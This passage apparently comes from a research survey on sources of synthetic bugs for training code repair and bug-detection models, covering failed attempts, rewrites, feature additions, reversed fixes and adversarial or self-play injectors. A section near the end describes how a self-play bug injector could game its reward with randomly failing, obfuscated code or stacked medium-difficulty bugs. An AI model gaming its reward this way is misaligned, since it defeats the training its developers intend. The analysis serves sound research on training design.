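One way to get bugs that nobody has to invent is to give a model ordinary programming tasks, without asking for bugs, and collect its mistakes.

Bugs from ordinary development work are arguably more realistic, because people and models make most of their mistakes while trying to write correct code. Such mistakes reflect what is hard about the task, such as remembering every caller or noticing that a library function does only almost the right thing. An injector asked for a bug starts from working code and picks somewhere to damage it. Sonwane and colleagues argue that this puts deliberate bugs outside the distribution of real ones.

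Such a difference can make a detector less accurate. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) trained a verifier on mutated code, and the share of wrong programs it rejected fell from 91% to 74% as the bugs became less like those it was trained on.

Researchers have collected accidental bugs from four kinds of work. Here is how each could produce a bug in the merge function.

| Source | What happens | Resulting code |
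|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt | a model writes the function from a task description and forgets to sort | `in intervals` |
| Rewrite | a model reimplements the function inside its project and keeps touching intervals apart | `start < merged[-1][1]` |
| New feature | an agent adds an option, `gap=0`, for merging intervals that nearly touch | `start - merged[-1][1] < gap` |
| Reversed fix | a pipeline undoes an old commit that added the call to `max()` | `merged[-1][1] = end` |

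In the third row, the new condition is false for touching intervals when `gap` is 0. Every existing caller therefore gets the boundary bug, although the agent only meant to add an option. The same bug can be introduced by accident or on request, so the two methods should be compared on the mix of bugs they produce.

### Keeping failed attempts

The simplest source is a model's wrong answers to programming problems. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled programs from three open models at temperature 0.6 and kept wrong ones that passed a weak check, calling them "counterfeits". For HumanEval, a program had to pass at least 10% of an extended test set. For LeetCode interview problems, it had to run to the end and give a wrong answer, which excludes any program that crashes on an undefined name.

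They then tested how well models could detect the counterfeits, using five correct programs and five counterfeits per problem. CodeLlama-34B, DeepSeek-Coder-33B and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they tended to judge the counterfeits correct. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time. These models are long out of date, so we can't infer much about current detectors from their scores.

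Other findings may have lasted better. Counterfeits from weaker models were about as hard to judge as those from stronger ones, and models were no worse at judging their own counterfeits than those from other models. Most mistakes were flawed algorithms, misread or ignored details of the specification, or missed corner cases. These bugs are fairly deep, partly because the filter had already removed many of the shallow ones.

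A failed attempt isn't labeled with its errors, so it isn't enough on its own to train a critic. Comparing it with the reference solution may not help, because that solution may use a completely different method. *Failed Rollouts Still Teach* (2026) instead matches each failure to the most similar program in a bank of verified ones, which can be the model's own successful attempts. Its repair models learned faster from the nearest verified program than from one further away. The paper measured only repair, but a critic could use the same comparison to find the faulty lines.

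### Rewriting a function from its description

Failed attempts at short problems don't resemble bugs in large projects. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to real Python projects. A program deletes a function's body but leaves its name, parameters and description, and a model that can see the rest of the file implements it again. If the new version fails a test that the original passed, it counts as a bug.

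For comparison, Yang and colleagues also asked a model directly for bugs. Their prompt shows three suggestions chosen at random from nine, such as getting a loop boundary wrong or silently swallowing an error. They also created bugs without asking for them in words, by editing the code with fixed rules and by having a model undo old pull requests.

To compare the bugs as training data, they fine-tuned the same small 7-billion-parameter model on 507 successful repairs of bugs from each source. The last column shows how many of the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified each fine-tuned model fixed.

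| Source of the bugs | Edits that broke a test | Median lines changed | Fixer's solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a bug | 56.0% | 3 | 5.7% |
| Rewrite | 35.0% | 24 | 8.8% |
| Fixed rules | 40.2% | 5 | 8.6% |
| Undone pull request | 33.8% | 14 | 9.2% |

Asking a model for a bug produced the most usable bugs but the worst fixer. This fits the argument against deliberate bugs, but the results from the fixed rules don't. Removing a loop or swapping two operands at random doesn't resemble ordinary development, yet it trained a fixer about as good as the one trained on bugs from rewrites. Something other than intention must matter too, perhaps variety, since the 13 rules apply to whatever code is there, while a model tends to repeat the same bugs. The margins of error are also large, at 1.5 to 1.8 points either way.

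The share of fixed-rule edits that pass validation also depends on the projects and their programming language. SWE-bench (2026) reports that only 17% of 35,697 such edits passed in a JavaScript version of SWE-smith.

In *SWE-Synth*, Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025) used only rewriting, on functions and whole classes from seven Python projects. For some of the bugs, they favoured code that many tests execute. Of 21,804 rewrites, 9,459 compiled and failed a test. One rewrite changed how pydantic, a library for checking data, handles Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. It used `b64encode` where the original used `encodebytes`. The two give almost the same output, but only `encodebytes` inserts line breaks.

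This is a realistic mistake, and it also shows a weakness of the method. If a function's description omits a detail of its behaviour, a rewrite can match the description and still fail a test. In the merge function, a description that says only "merge overlapping intervals" doesn't settle whether [1, 3] and [3, 5] overlap. A rewrite with `<` is then a reasonable interpretation, but the pipeline labels it a bug. A detector given the same description can only guess what the tests require.

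Pham and colleagues asked 11 people with Python experience to tell synthetic bugs from real ones. The participants were right in 55% of 377 judgements. They identified only 45% of the synthetic bugs, partly because they tended to answer "real" for both kinds. They gave that answer for 65% of the real bugs and 55% of the synthetic ones. The ten-point difference suggests that synthetic bugs were hard to recognise but not indistinguishable from real ones.

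Pham and colleagues trained fixers with 14 billion parameters on equal amounts of synthetic and real data and got similar results. With 1,000 successful repairs from each source, the fixer trained on synthetic data solved 11.67% of the 300 real bugs in SWE-bench Lite and the one trained on real data solved 11.33%, a difference of one bug. On another set of real bugs, the fixer trained on real data did better, with 19.56% against 17.67%. With all the available data, the synthetic version reached 15.3% and the real version 13%, but the synthetic data contained about four times as many bugs. The main advantage of rewriting here is therefore that it can produce more bugs.

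Rewriting a whole class produced harder bugs than rewriting one function, but not better training data. The repair agent failed on 94% of the class-level bugs and 87% of the function-level ones. A fixer trained on 400 successful repairs of class-level bugs solved 9.67% of SWE-bench Lite, while one trained on 400 repairs of function-level bugs solved 12.00%. Yang and colleagues also found no clear link between difficulty and training value. Fixers trained on each of four sets of bugs, ordered from easiest to hardest, had solve rates of 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%.

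One of the main benefits of injection is that the difference between the two versions shows where the fault is. Rewriting also weakens this benefit, because a rewrite may change 24 lines of which only one is wrong. Pham and colleagues noticed a version of this problem when they trained a fixer to restore the original code. It solved 0.67% of SWE-bench Lite, while a fixer with the same set-up trained on model-written repairs solved 3.00%. A critic trained on the raw differences would learn to flag harmless changes, so its training data needs a smaller repair or an explanation from another model.

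### Adding a feature and keeping what breaks

Most programmers change existing software more often than they rewrite a function from scratch. BugPilot, the pipeline that Sonwane and colleagues built, imitates this using SWE-agent, which lets a language model read and edit files and run commands in a project. Sonwane's team used Claude Sonnet 4 to compare two sets of instructions in the 128 projects that Yang and colleagues had set up.

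For one set, BugInstruct, the agent's task is to introduce a bug deliberately. The bug must break an existing test, but careful reading of the code must not reliably reveal the cause. The agent plans the bug, makes the edits and checks that a test fails. For the other set, FeatAdd, the agent's task is to choose a new feature, plan it and add it without breaking anything. The feature must involve related changes in at least two files. In both cases, the pipeline keeps the result if an existing test fails, and a model writes a bug report from the test output.

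The bugs came out very different. The right-hand column gives the same figures for real bugs.

| | BugInstruct | FeatAdd | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 1.3 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Length of the patch, in tokens | 435 | 4,376 | 394 |
| Claude Sonnet 4's solve rate | 54.6% | 41.4% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5's solve rate | 67.8% | 53.4% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o's solve rate | 13.4% | 18.5% | 29.3% |

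FeatAdd's bugs were spread most evenly over the ten types that OpenAI's o3 model had derived from the data, and their distribution was close to that of real bugs in two collections. SWE-smith's bugs were mostly logic errors. Most BugInstruct bugs involved stale or inconsistent state, or two parts of a program sharing an object when each should have its own copy.

BugInstruct's narrow range of bugs may come from its prompt, though Sonwane and colleagues attribute it to the bugs being intentional. The prompt suggests five kinds of bug, all involving shared or changing state, such as changes deep inside nested data or global variables that make a function depend on what ran before. The agent seems to have followed these suggestions. Broader suggestions might have produced a broader range of bugs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of intention.

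FeatAdd bugs resemble real bugs in size far less than BugInstruct bugs do. The comparison is unfair to FeatAdd because SWE-bench records the patch that fixed each bug, and the commit that introduced the bug may have been as large as a feature. Size may also explain part of the difficulty of FeatAdd bugs, since a fixer has to search a whole feature for the fault. Excluding new files, however, a typical FeatAdd bug changed only 2.2 files, compared with 1.5 for BugInstruct. When GPT-4o was the fixer, BugInstruct bugs were harder to fix than FeatAdd bugs.

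#### What a fixer learned from the accidental bugs

To test the bugs' value for training, Sonwane and colleagues started with 5,621 successful repairs by Claude Sonnet 4 of bugs from SWE-smith and from R2E-Gym, a collection made by undoing real commits. They fine-tuned models with 32 and 14 billion parameters on this set and then on about 1,200 more repairs of bugs from one source. They scored each model by the share of the 500 real bugs in SWE-bench Verified that it solved, averaged over three runs.

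| Added to the base data | 32B fixer | 14B fixer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.87% | 41.13% |
| BugInstruct | 49.87% | not reported |
| SWE-smith | 50.53% | not reported |
| R2E-Gym | 50.73% | not reported |
| FeatAdd | 51.93% | 40.40% |

With the larger model, adding FeatAdd bugs worked best and adding BugInstruct bugs gave no improvement. FeatAdd led BugInstruct by about ten fixed bugs out of 500, and R2E-Gym by about six. The smaller model fixed about four fewer bugs with FeatAdd added. Differences this small could easily come from chance, and FeatAdd seemed to help the larger model but hurt the smaller one, so these results are weak evidence that accidental bugs train models to fix bugs better.

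Reinforcement learning on FeatAdd bugs raised the 32B model from 49.87% to 52.40% and the 14B model from 41.13% to 42.20%. Sonwane and colleagues report that the same method gave no significant gain with bugs from the base set.

If FeatAdd helps because it gives practice on large changes, it should help particularly with real bugs whose fixes span several files. SWE-bench Verified has 40 of these. The 32B model solved an average of 1.67% of them after fine-tuning on FeatAdd and 2.50% after fine-tuning on SWE-smith. Both figures amount to one bug or less, so the test is too small to confirm or rule out this explanation.

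#### Tests that the feature made out of date

A failing test doesn't always mean that the new code is wrong. Sonwane and colleagues print nine examples of FeatAdd bug reports, and at least two of them look like false labels. In one, the agent added a new category of data to Faker, a library that generates fake names and addresses. A test compares the available categories with a fixed list, so the addition made it fail. In the other, a test for a syntax-highlighting library failed because its stored values needed updating, and the failure message congratulated the developer on improving the contrast of a colour scheme.

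A human developer would change the test in both cases. The pipeline instead labels the code buggy, so a detector trained on it would learn that adding a category is a mistake. Nine examples are too few to show how common this is, but the risk is specific to adding features, because a new feature is supposed to change what the program does. A model could screen the failures by checking whether the code broke the project's stated behaviour or only an outdated expectation, though it would sometimes get this wrong.

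For training detectors, FeatAdd has an advantage that the repair experiments don't measure. A BugInstruct patch consists of little but the bug, so a detector could learn to flag any small edit without an obvious purpose. A FeatAdd patch looks like a normal pull request, in which most of the code is fine. The FeatAdd runs that broke no tests also supply correct examples written by the same agent under the same instructions, so the detector can't separate buggy patches from correct ones by style. However, some of these "correct" examples will contain bugs that the tests missed. Nobody seems to have trained a detector this way yet.

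### Reversing real fixes

Every bug fix in a project's history corrects a bug that someone really made. Undoing the fix brings the bug back without needing a model to make a mistake.

Researchers first used reversed fixes to train injectors several years before language models could edit whole projects. *Learning How to Mutate Source Code from Bug-Fixes* (2018) collected 787,178 fixing commits from Java projects and trained a model to turn the fixed version of a method into the buggy one. *Using Transfer Learning for Code-Related Tasks* (2022) reports that this approach reproduced the exact original bug in 17% of 11,559 test methods. The bugs it produced in the other 83% may still have been realistic, since most methods can go wrong in many realistic ways.

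Clean fixes are hard to find. Drain and colleagues searched 100,000 Python projects and took every commit with the word "fix" in its message, about a fifth of all commits. They judged this filter about as precise as stricter ones, but described the data as extremely noisy.

Old patches are also hard to undo. Yang and colleagues first tried to reverse them with git, but this failed for most patches. In 100 patches they examined from one project, most of the fixes were still present but the surrounding code had moved. They therefore gave a model the old patch and the current file and had it rewrite the file without the fix. When they tested this on 100 known bugs from Django, a web framework, they recovered 92, and 84 of these broke exactly the same tests as the original bug.

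This gives at most one bug per fix. Chen and colleagues instead trained an injector on reversed fixes, so that it could put similar bugs into code that never had them.

#### How SWE-at-Scale learns to break code

Chen and colleagues started with more than 134,000 pairs of issues and fixes. For each pair, they applied the fix to the buggy files and computed the patch that turns the fixed version back into the buggy one. They checked that both patches applied cleanly and removed changes that were mostly imports, comments or formatting. They then balanced the set across bug types, projects and file lengths as far as the data allowed, and checked the selected patches by hand. This left 13,407 reversed fixes from 688 projects, none of which appears in SWE-bench Verified, the source of the code for their tests.

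They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on these pairs. The model receives a complete, correct file with numbered lines and writes a patch that breaks it. The input doesn't indicate where the bug should go, so the model learns to choose both the location and the change.

A second version, SWE-at-Scale+, separates deciding what bug to add from editing the code. For each reversed fix, a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, described the change in words: where it goes, what the code does now, what to modify, what to leave alone and what effect to expect. The injector learns to write these descriptions, and another model, the executor, makes the edits. For the merge function, the injector might describe setting the end of the last merged interval to the end of the new one.

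The executor gets the description as an ordinary request to modify code, without being told that the change is a bug. This is meant to keep its assumptions about bugs from affecting the result. If told the purpose, it might add a textbook bug or mark the fault with a comment. Withholding the purpose could lead it to "correct" a change that looks wrong, but the high success rate suggests that this doesn't happen too often.

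With up to five attempts per file, SWE-at-Scale+ produced a usable bug for 94.0% of files, SWE-at-Scale for 72.6%, and the best version of rewriting for 72.2%. FeatAdd did much worse because an agent that adds a feature may not break anything.

The most direct evidence on realism comes from the same study, in which three engineers compared injected bugs with real ones. They preferred the injected bugs in 51.8% of cases for the best version of rewriting, 55.9% for SWE-at-Scale and 61.2% for SWE-at-Scale+. FeatAdd also did well, while bugs from a direct request did considerably worse. This supports the claim that requested bugs look less natural, though only three people judged them. SWE-at-Scale+ may owe part of its lead to the larger model that wrote its training descriptions.

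#### How hard the bugs are to repair

Chen and colleagues also had four models repair bugs from each source. For the three older methods, the table shows results on bugs that DeepSeek-V4-Flash injected.

| Source of the bugs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real) | 91.8% | 69.6% | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| Request for a bug | 79.9% | 35.8% | 57.8% | 64.0% |
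| Rewrite | 67.8% | 25.1% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| FeatAdd | 58.6% | 37.9% | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| SWE-at-Scale | 48.5% | 31.7% | 42.2% | 44.4% |
| SWE-at-Scale+ | 33.2% | 16.8% | 35.3% | 37.0% |

Bugs from SWE-at-Scale+ were the hardest for every fixer. Chen and colleagues say that both versions consistently beat the older methods, but GPT-5.4-mini solved a smaller share of the rewrites than of the first version's bugs.

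The FeatAdd row is probably based on only 29 bugs, because its figures of 58.62%, 37.93% and 62.07% (twice) match 17, 11 and 18 out of 29 to two decimal places. With 29 bugs, the uncertainty is about nine percentage points either way, so it is unclear how FeatAdd compares with the other sources.

The real bugs were the easiest by far, so the low solve rates aren't a sign of realism.

#### More projects, and lower costs

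Training on more projects gave more varied bugs. Chen and colleagues trained several injectors on 2,000 reversed fixes each, varying the number of projects the fixes came from between 5 and 100. The entropy of bug types within a file rose with the number of projects, and the share of usable bugs stayed about the same or improved slightly. This suggests that a designer limited to a fixed number of fixes should take a few from each of many projects.

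But they ran this test at temperature 0, so it's unclear how large the effect would be with proper sampling. The experiments on temperature and number of attempts used the injector trained on all 688 projects. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern for fixers, whose solve rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of projects in their training data.

SWE-at-Scale uses 17,450 tokens per bug on average, and FeatAdd uses 2.29 million, about 130 times as many. A direct request takes 4,460 to 10,230 tokens and a rewrite takes 34,920 to 62,820, depending on the model. At 50 cents per million tokens, 10,000 bugs would cost about $87 with SWE-at-Scale and $11,450 with FeatAdd. The $87 leaves out the one-time cost of collecting fixes and training the injector.

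### Limits of relying on accidents

Accidental bugs become rarer as models improve. Sonwane and colleagues point out that FeatAdd would stop working if the agent no longer broke anything. If each attempt to add a feature costs 40 cents, a bug costs $1.20 when one attempt in three breaks a test and $20 when only one in fifty does.

They suggest having a weaker model do the work, such as the one being trained. Two studies give this some support. Gu and colleagues found that weak models' mistakes were as hard to judge as strong models' mistakes, and Pham and colleagues found little difference between fixers trained on rewrites from models with 0.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters. The smallest model differed mainly in that only 9% of its rewrites were usable, against 57% for the other two. But those fixers solved between 9.67% and 10.67% of the test bugs, while the same model without this training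 solved 11.00%. Since no version of the training helped, we can't learn much from Pham and colleagues' experiment about which version is best.

If a detector will check code from the strongest models, it most needs to learn those models' rare errors. A weaker model may also make different errors, so training on them can introduce another distribution shift. Reversed fixes don't depend on a model making mistakes, but they mostly record human mistakes, which may differ from the strongest models' errors too.

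It is also hard to control which bugs ordinary work produces. A designer who needs more concurrency bugs can't request them from an agent that is supposed to avoid bugs. Sonwane and colleagues propose controlling the features instead, so a designer could ask for features that involve several threads and hope that some of them introduce concurrency bugs. SWE-at-Scale+ offers more control because it describes bugs before editing the code. A program could sort the descriptions by type and implement only the ones needed, although the injector can describe only the kinds of bugs it has learned to describe.

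A detector trained on reversed fixes learns from bugs that someone noticed, reported and fixed. People notice a crash quickly, while a slightly wrong average in a report may stay for years. Code with many users also gets more fixes than code with few. The detector may therefore be weakest on the silent errors that people also miss. The injectors of Wei and colleagues use a project's history differently but have the same gap.

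Another limitation of all the methods that work inside existing projects is that they keep a bug only if a test fails. In a well-run project, a developer who sees a failing test fixes the code before anyone else receives it, so the bugs that reach users are mostly the ones that the existing tests missed. FeatAdd imitates how programmers introduce bugs, but keeps the ones that ordinary development would have caught. Reversed fixes do better when the tests include one that a developer wrote along with the fix, because that test exposes a bug that the earlier tests missed. An injector that puts a similar bug into new code loses this advantage, since nobody has written a test for it there.

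## What happens when the injector is trained against a fixer or detector?

Most of the injectors described so far keep producing the same mix of bugs as the detector improves, so more and more of those bugs become too easy to teach it anything. One remedy is to train the injector too, rewarding it for bugs that the detector misses. The injector can also be trained against a fixer and rewarded for bugs that the fixer fails to repair. The risk is that the injector learns to make bugs that are hard to find or fix for reasons unrelated to the mistakes programmers make.

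### BugLab's selector and detector

*Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) introduced BugLab, the first clear example of training an injector against a detector. In BugLab, a selector model picks an edit that puts a bug into a correct function. A detector model then has to locate the bug and choose the edit that undoes it, or answer that there is no bug. The detector's loss is high when it gives the right answer a low probability.

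Let $s$ be a correct function, $e$ the edit that the selector draws, $s_e$ the function after the edit and $e^{-1}$ the edit that undoes it. The training objective is

$$\max_\phi \, \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s} \, \mathbb{E}_{e \sim S_\phi(s)} \left[ L_\theta\left(s_e, e^{-1}\right) \right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the detector's parameters and $\phi$ for the selector's. Training the detector lowers the loss $L$, and training the selector raises it.

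The selector chooses among edits that four rules permit, rather than writing code itself. The rules allow it to use a different variable, swap two arguments in a call, replace an operator with a compatible one, or change a common constant (a whole number from −2 to 2, or true and false). One short function in the paper allows 63 such edits, and trying them all on every function would take too long, so the selector samples five per function. The detector trains on the five edited versions and the original, and the selector then trains to favour whichever edit the detector did worst on.

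Allamanis and colleagues compared this with edits chosen at random. They tested the detectors on about 760,000 functions, nine in ten of which had a random bug, and on PyPIBugs, a set of 2,374 real bugs from the history of Python packages. They built PyPIBugs by searching for small fixes that matched one of the four rules and checking each one by hand. The first two columns of figures show how often the detector's full answer was right. The last column shows how often it recognised real code as correct after the developers had fixed the bug.

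| Edits used in training | Random bugs | Real bugs | Fixed code recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, fixed set | 62.4% | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| Random, new ones throughout | 69.4% | 21.2% | 47.5% |
| Chosen by the selector | 69.6% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| Chosen by the selector, plus harmless rewrites | 70.3% | 26.4% | 32.6% |

(These figures are for a network that reads code as a graph of linked tokens and variables. The harmless rewrites include renaming variables and deleting comments.)

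Compared with new random edits, the selector made almost no difference on random bugs, but it helped the detector solve about 70 more real ones. Testing on random bugs alone would not have shown this benefit. Some of the gain may come from the detector flagging more code, since it raised a false alarm on 67% of the fixed functions, up from 53%. But that can't explain all of it, because the area under the precision–recall curve, which accounts for false alarms at every confidence level, also rose, from 0.108 to 0.160.

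The detector still raised too many false alarms to be practical. When Allamanis and colleagues ran their best version on popular Python packages, only 19 of 1,000 warnings pointed to real bugs. Another of their tests helps explain why. On an equal mix of correct functions and functions with a wrong variable, the detector caught 84% of the bugs and 74% of its warnings were right, which implies that it flagged about 30% of the correct functions. If only one function in a hundred had such a bug, fewer than 3% of the warnings would be right.

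#### Hard to find because nothing is wrong

BugLab never runs the code, so an edit that doesn't change the program's behavior, such as swapping the arguments of `max()` in the merge function, still counts as a bug. The detector can't find anything wrong with such an edit, so its loss is high, and training pushes the selector towards more of them. Allamanis and colleagues found the same problem in real code. Python's `find` method returns −1 when it finds nothing and never returns anything lower, so testing for `== -1` is equivalent to testing for `<= -1`, but the detector reported such tests as bugs. Most of the false alarms concerned constants, many of which are settings with no single right value, such as how often to retry a network request.

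The selector learned to make harder bugs. Over six days of training, a separate, fixed detector's accuracy on them fell from 64.2% to 60.5%. But the bugs did not become more realistic. Swapped arguments were too common, at 23.8% of the selector's bugs against 11.9% of real ones, and so were wrong constants, at 12.4% against 3.7%. Many edits of these two types are probably harmless. Wrong comparison operators were too rare, at 7.4% against 17.1%. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the selector's mix of bug types and the real mix works out to 0.24, the same as for random edits.

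### One model in both roles

Running tests filters out harmless edits. Wei and colleagues do this in Self-play SWE-RL, where a single 32-billion-parameter model acts as both the injector and its opponent, a fixer. The model gets one prompt for injecting bugs and another for repairing them, and reinforcement learning updates the same parameters in both roles. The method needs only a project's code and its installed dependencies, because the injector works out how to run the tests.

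The injector submits a patch that adds the bug, a second patch that deletes or weakens some of the tests that would catch it, and a script for running the tests. The fixer starts from a project with both patches applied. Instead of a bug report, it receives the missing tests and has to make the code pass them. Wei and colleagues also delete the project's version history so the fixer can't look up the original code.

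A bug counts only if it passes a series of automatic checks:

1. The chosen test files exist, and a script can read off which tests passed.
2. Enough tests pass on the original code.
3. The patch changes a minimum number of files and makes a minimum number of tests fail.
4. Weakening the tests hides at least some of those failures.
5. Every changed file contributes to the bug. To check this, a program restores one file at a time, and each time at least one failing test has to pass again.

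The fixer then makes several attempts, typically eight. If $s$ is the solve rate, the injector's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if a check fails} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the fixer repairs a bug in a quarter of its attempts, the reward is $1 - 1.8 \times 0.25 = 0.55$. The reward falls to 0.1 at a solve rate of one half and to −0.35 at three quarters. The scheme relies on random sampling, because greedy decoding would make the eight attempts nearly identical and the solve rate would almost always be 0 or 1.

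The highest possible reward is 0.775, for a bug that the fixer repairs exactly once in eight attempts. But aiming for this is risky, because a bug with a true solve rate of one in eight has a 34% chance of surviving all eight attempts, and then it earns −0.8. If the true solve rate is $p$ and the fixer makes $G$ attempts, the average reward for a valid bug is

$$1 - 1.8p - 1.8(1-p)^G$$

With eight attempts per bug, the injector's expected reward peaks at 0.37, when the bug's true solve rate is about 26%. At a true solve rate of 12.5%, the expected reward is only 0.16.

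### What the difficulty reward contributed

Training raised the share of real bugs that the model repaired by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Throughout training, the model also repaired more bugs than a version trained in the same projects on issue descriptions and tests written or curated by people. These results all measure repair rather than detection.

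Little of this came from rewarding difficulty. The model did almost as well when Wei and colleagues gave the injector +1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one. They suspect that a solve rate estimated from a few attempts is too noisy to learn from, and the reward formula supports this. Bugs with true solve rates of 25% and 50% differ by 0.28 in average reward, while chance typically shifts a single bug's reward by 0.3 to 0.45.

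Self-play must therefore have helped in some other way. A version that trained only on repair, with bugs saved from early self-play, did worse than the full method, and a version that trained only on injection became worse at repair. The full method may do better because the current model keeps making new bugs to train on. The model may also learn something useful by injecting bugs, since it has to find out which tests cover which code.

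#### Three ways of asking for a bug

Wei and colleagues also compared three injection prompts on the 1,231 problems of the two benchmarks combined. The plain request, which led to superficial one-line edits, produced the worst fixer. A prompt that told the injector to remove large pieces of code while keeping the project runnable did better. The best results came from choosing at random between that prompt and one that told the injector to undo changes from the project's history. Wei and colleagues describe the differences as subtle, and on SWE-bench Verified alone the standard error is about two percentage points, so the order of the two better prompts could be due to chance.

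The plain prompt did worst even though its injector received the same difficulty reward. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce bugs the injector already produces sometimes, so the prompt still matters a lot.

What suits a fixer may not suit a detector, however. Suppose the injector removes the merging step from the merge function:

```python
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        merged.append([start, end])
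```

When the injector removes a function's logic, a fixer has to write it again, which is good practice, but a detector only has to notice, for example, that a function called `merge` never merges anything. Almost any test would also reveal that.

#### Bugs made from failed repairs

Removing code also means the fixer mostly practices writing missing code. For more variety, Wei and colleagues turn the fixer's failed attempts into new bugs, which they call higher-order bugs. In the example above, the fixer might restore the merging step but write `start < merged[-1][1]`. If one of the tests has touching intervals, this attempt fails, and the fixer's next task is to repair the boundary bug it just wrote.

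In this way, a shallow bug leads to a deeper one that, like bugs in ordinary development, came from an attempt to write correct code. Wei and colleagues stop after one round because further rounds are more likely to repeat existing bugs.

The method depends on good tests. If no test includes touching intervals, an attempt that mishandles them counts as a successful repair, and the fixer gets a reward for writing a boundary bug.

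#### How an injector could game the reward

An injector can reach the ideal solve rate without making useful bugs. Wei and colleagues describe an extreme strategy in which it adds code that fails at random, with the probability set to produce that rate, then makes the whole project so hard to read that nobody can find the addition. The fixer can't learn anything from such a task, but the injector still earns its reward. The argument is theoretical, and a model might need a lot of information about its own training to come up with this strategy.

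A milder version seems more likely in practice. The injector could find one kind of bug whose difficulty it can adjust and produce only that, or it could combine several bugs of medium difficulty. Suppose the fixer repairs each of two bugs half the time, independently. Each bug alone earns a reward of 0.1. If both are in one program, the fixer repairs both 25% of the time and the injector earns 0.55, although neither bug is any deeper and the combined program would be easier for a verifier.

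Wei and colleagues recommend drawing on many real projects and keeping the injector close to the strategy in its instructions. They note that their method doesn't control where the bugs go, so repeated sampling from one project can produce duplicates. They suggest giving the injector a particular file or piece of code to start from, much as other pipelines choose a location at random.

Training critics this way would be harder, because a critic needs descriptions of the bugs as well as the bugs themselves. Wei and colleagues tried having their model write bug reports during self-play, but the reports tended to copy the tests, contradict themselves and repeat the same patterns.

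### Drift towards unrealistic bugs

Choi and colleagues studied what happens to realism during self-play. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model as both injector and fixer on short Python programs, and let the injector edit the text freely. The injector receives 1 for a valid bug if the fixer's solve rate is between 0.25 and 0.75, −0.2 if the rate is 0 or 1, and −1 for an invalid bug. The fixer makes four attempts, so the only rates between 0 and 1 are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and every valid bug that it repairs sometimes but not always earns the same reward.

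Their benchmark, BugSourceBench, has four faulty programs for each of 127 test problems. For the first, annotators made one to four small edits to a correct solution. For the second, they edited a wrong answer from GPT-5 mini, keeping it wrong. The other two are unedited wrong answers, one from a weaker model and one from a stronger model. The table shows the share of programs that each fixer repaired. The last column is for a remedy that Choi and colleagues call anchored self-play.

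| Source of the test bugs | Base model | Self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs inserted by people | 58.3% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| Model errors edited by people | 30.8% | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Errors from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.1% | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| Errors from gpt-oss-20b | 7.0% | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Average | 25.8% | 29.1% | 36.1% |

The bugs in the first row were injected deliberately, so they are not a sample of programmers' accidental mistakes. They are also the least subtle as measured by test failures, making 66% of a problem's tests fail on average, compared with 54% for the errors from gpt-oss-20b.

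#### How strong the drift is

During self-play, the injector's bugs became harder for a fixed fixer, and the fixer became better at repairing bugs from a fixed injector. On BugSourceBench, however, the fixer improved at first and then got worse, mainly on the two sources that involve people. Choi and colleagues conclude that the injector had drifted towards difficult but unrealistic bugs, and that the fixer had adapted to them.

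The final scores are weaker evidence of drift than the curves over time. Self-play ends above the base model on all four sources, so any decline was from its own earlier peak. With a different base model, it ends below the starting point on both sources that involve people, but only by 0.8 points, or one program out of 127. In another comparison in the same paper, self-play averages only 20.9%, with 31.7% on the bugs that people inserted. That would be a severe decline, but it does not fit the 29.1% in the main results, so the size of the drift is uncertain.

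The problem remained when the injector and the fixer had separate parameters. It also remained when the injector could make only certain changes to a program's syntax tree. That version averaged 23.4%, less than the model without any training.

#### Anchoring the injector to known bugs

Anchored self-play uses 900 reference bugs to make two changes. The first is a bonus for bugs that resemble them. Choi and colleagues embed the difference between the correct and the faulty program, and the bug's similarity is its average closeness to the five nearest reference bugs. The injector's reward for a valid bug $b$ becomes

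$$r(b) = r_{\text{difficulty}}(b) + 0.2 \, \operatorname{clip}\left(\text{sim}(b) - B\right)$$

Here $B$ is a running average of recent bugs' similarity to the reference bugs, and the clipping keeps the bonus within a fixed range. A bug gets a bonus only if it resembles the reference bugs more than the injector's recent bugs do on average. Embedding only the difference keeps the rest of the file from obscuring small edits.

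The second change replaces some of the injector's bugs with reference bugs when training the fixer. The injector doesn't learn from these rounds, because it did not produce the bugs. When Choi and colleagues updated it anyway, the average fell from 36.1% to 33.6%.

Mixing in reference bugs alone raised the average from 29.1% to 29.5%, and the similarity bonus alone raised it to 30.9%, but together they raised it to 36.1%. This is plausibly because the bonus keeps the injector's bugs realistic while the reference bugs keep the fixer training on real examples. About three quarters of the total gain came from the two sources of unedited model errors.

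The reference bugs come from the same four sources as the test bugs, although from different problems, so anchored self-play had information about the test that standard self-play lacked. Exposure to the reference bugs does not by itself explain the result, since a fixer trained on them alongside bugs from a frozen injector averaged only 27.9%. But the match between the reference and test sources clearly matters. On DebugBench, a collection of faulty solutions to LeetCode problems, anchoring improved on standard self-play by only 1.6 points, from 58.7% to 60.3%. When Choi and colleagues trained on DebugBench itself, anchoring's advantage grew to 7.6 points.

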